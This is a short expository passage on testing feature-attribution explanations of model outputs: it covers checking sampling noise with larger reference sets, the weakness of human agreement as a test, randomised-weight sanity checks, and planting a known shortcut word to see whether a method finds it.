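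For explanations of a model's own output, graders check the foil by comparing the methods' reference distributions and how each method defines an absent feature. The difference condition also applies, as Yavuz's comparison with other capital-city questions shows.

Many attribution methods use random samples, so the grader can check an explanation by repeating the calculation with a larger sample. When Merrick and Taly used 100 references for the bicycle prediction, the 95% confidence interval for the credit to the hour ran from −36 to 15 rentals. With their full test set, it ran from 0 to 5.1. Two runs with 100 references each could easily give the credit opposite signs because of sampling noise rather than a difference of framework.

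Agreement with people is a poor test of whether an explanation of a model's output is true. Sarpong and Commey warn that an attribution can highlight the part of a picture that people consider important even though the model used something else. A grader who expects a spider's legs to matter might give full marks to an explanation that highlights the legs when the model actually relied on the web. One basic test is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the attribution barely changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

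A better test is to train a model to rely on a known shortcut. For example, researchers can add a particular word to every positive review in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and then check whether each explanation method ranks that word near the top. The grader then knows at least one cause of the model's output. A method that passes this test may still miss causes that nobody planted.
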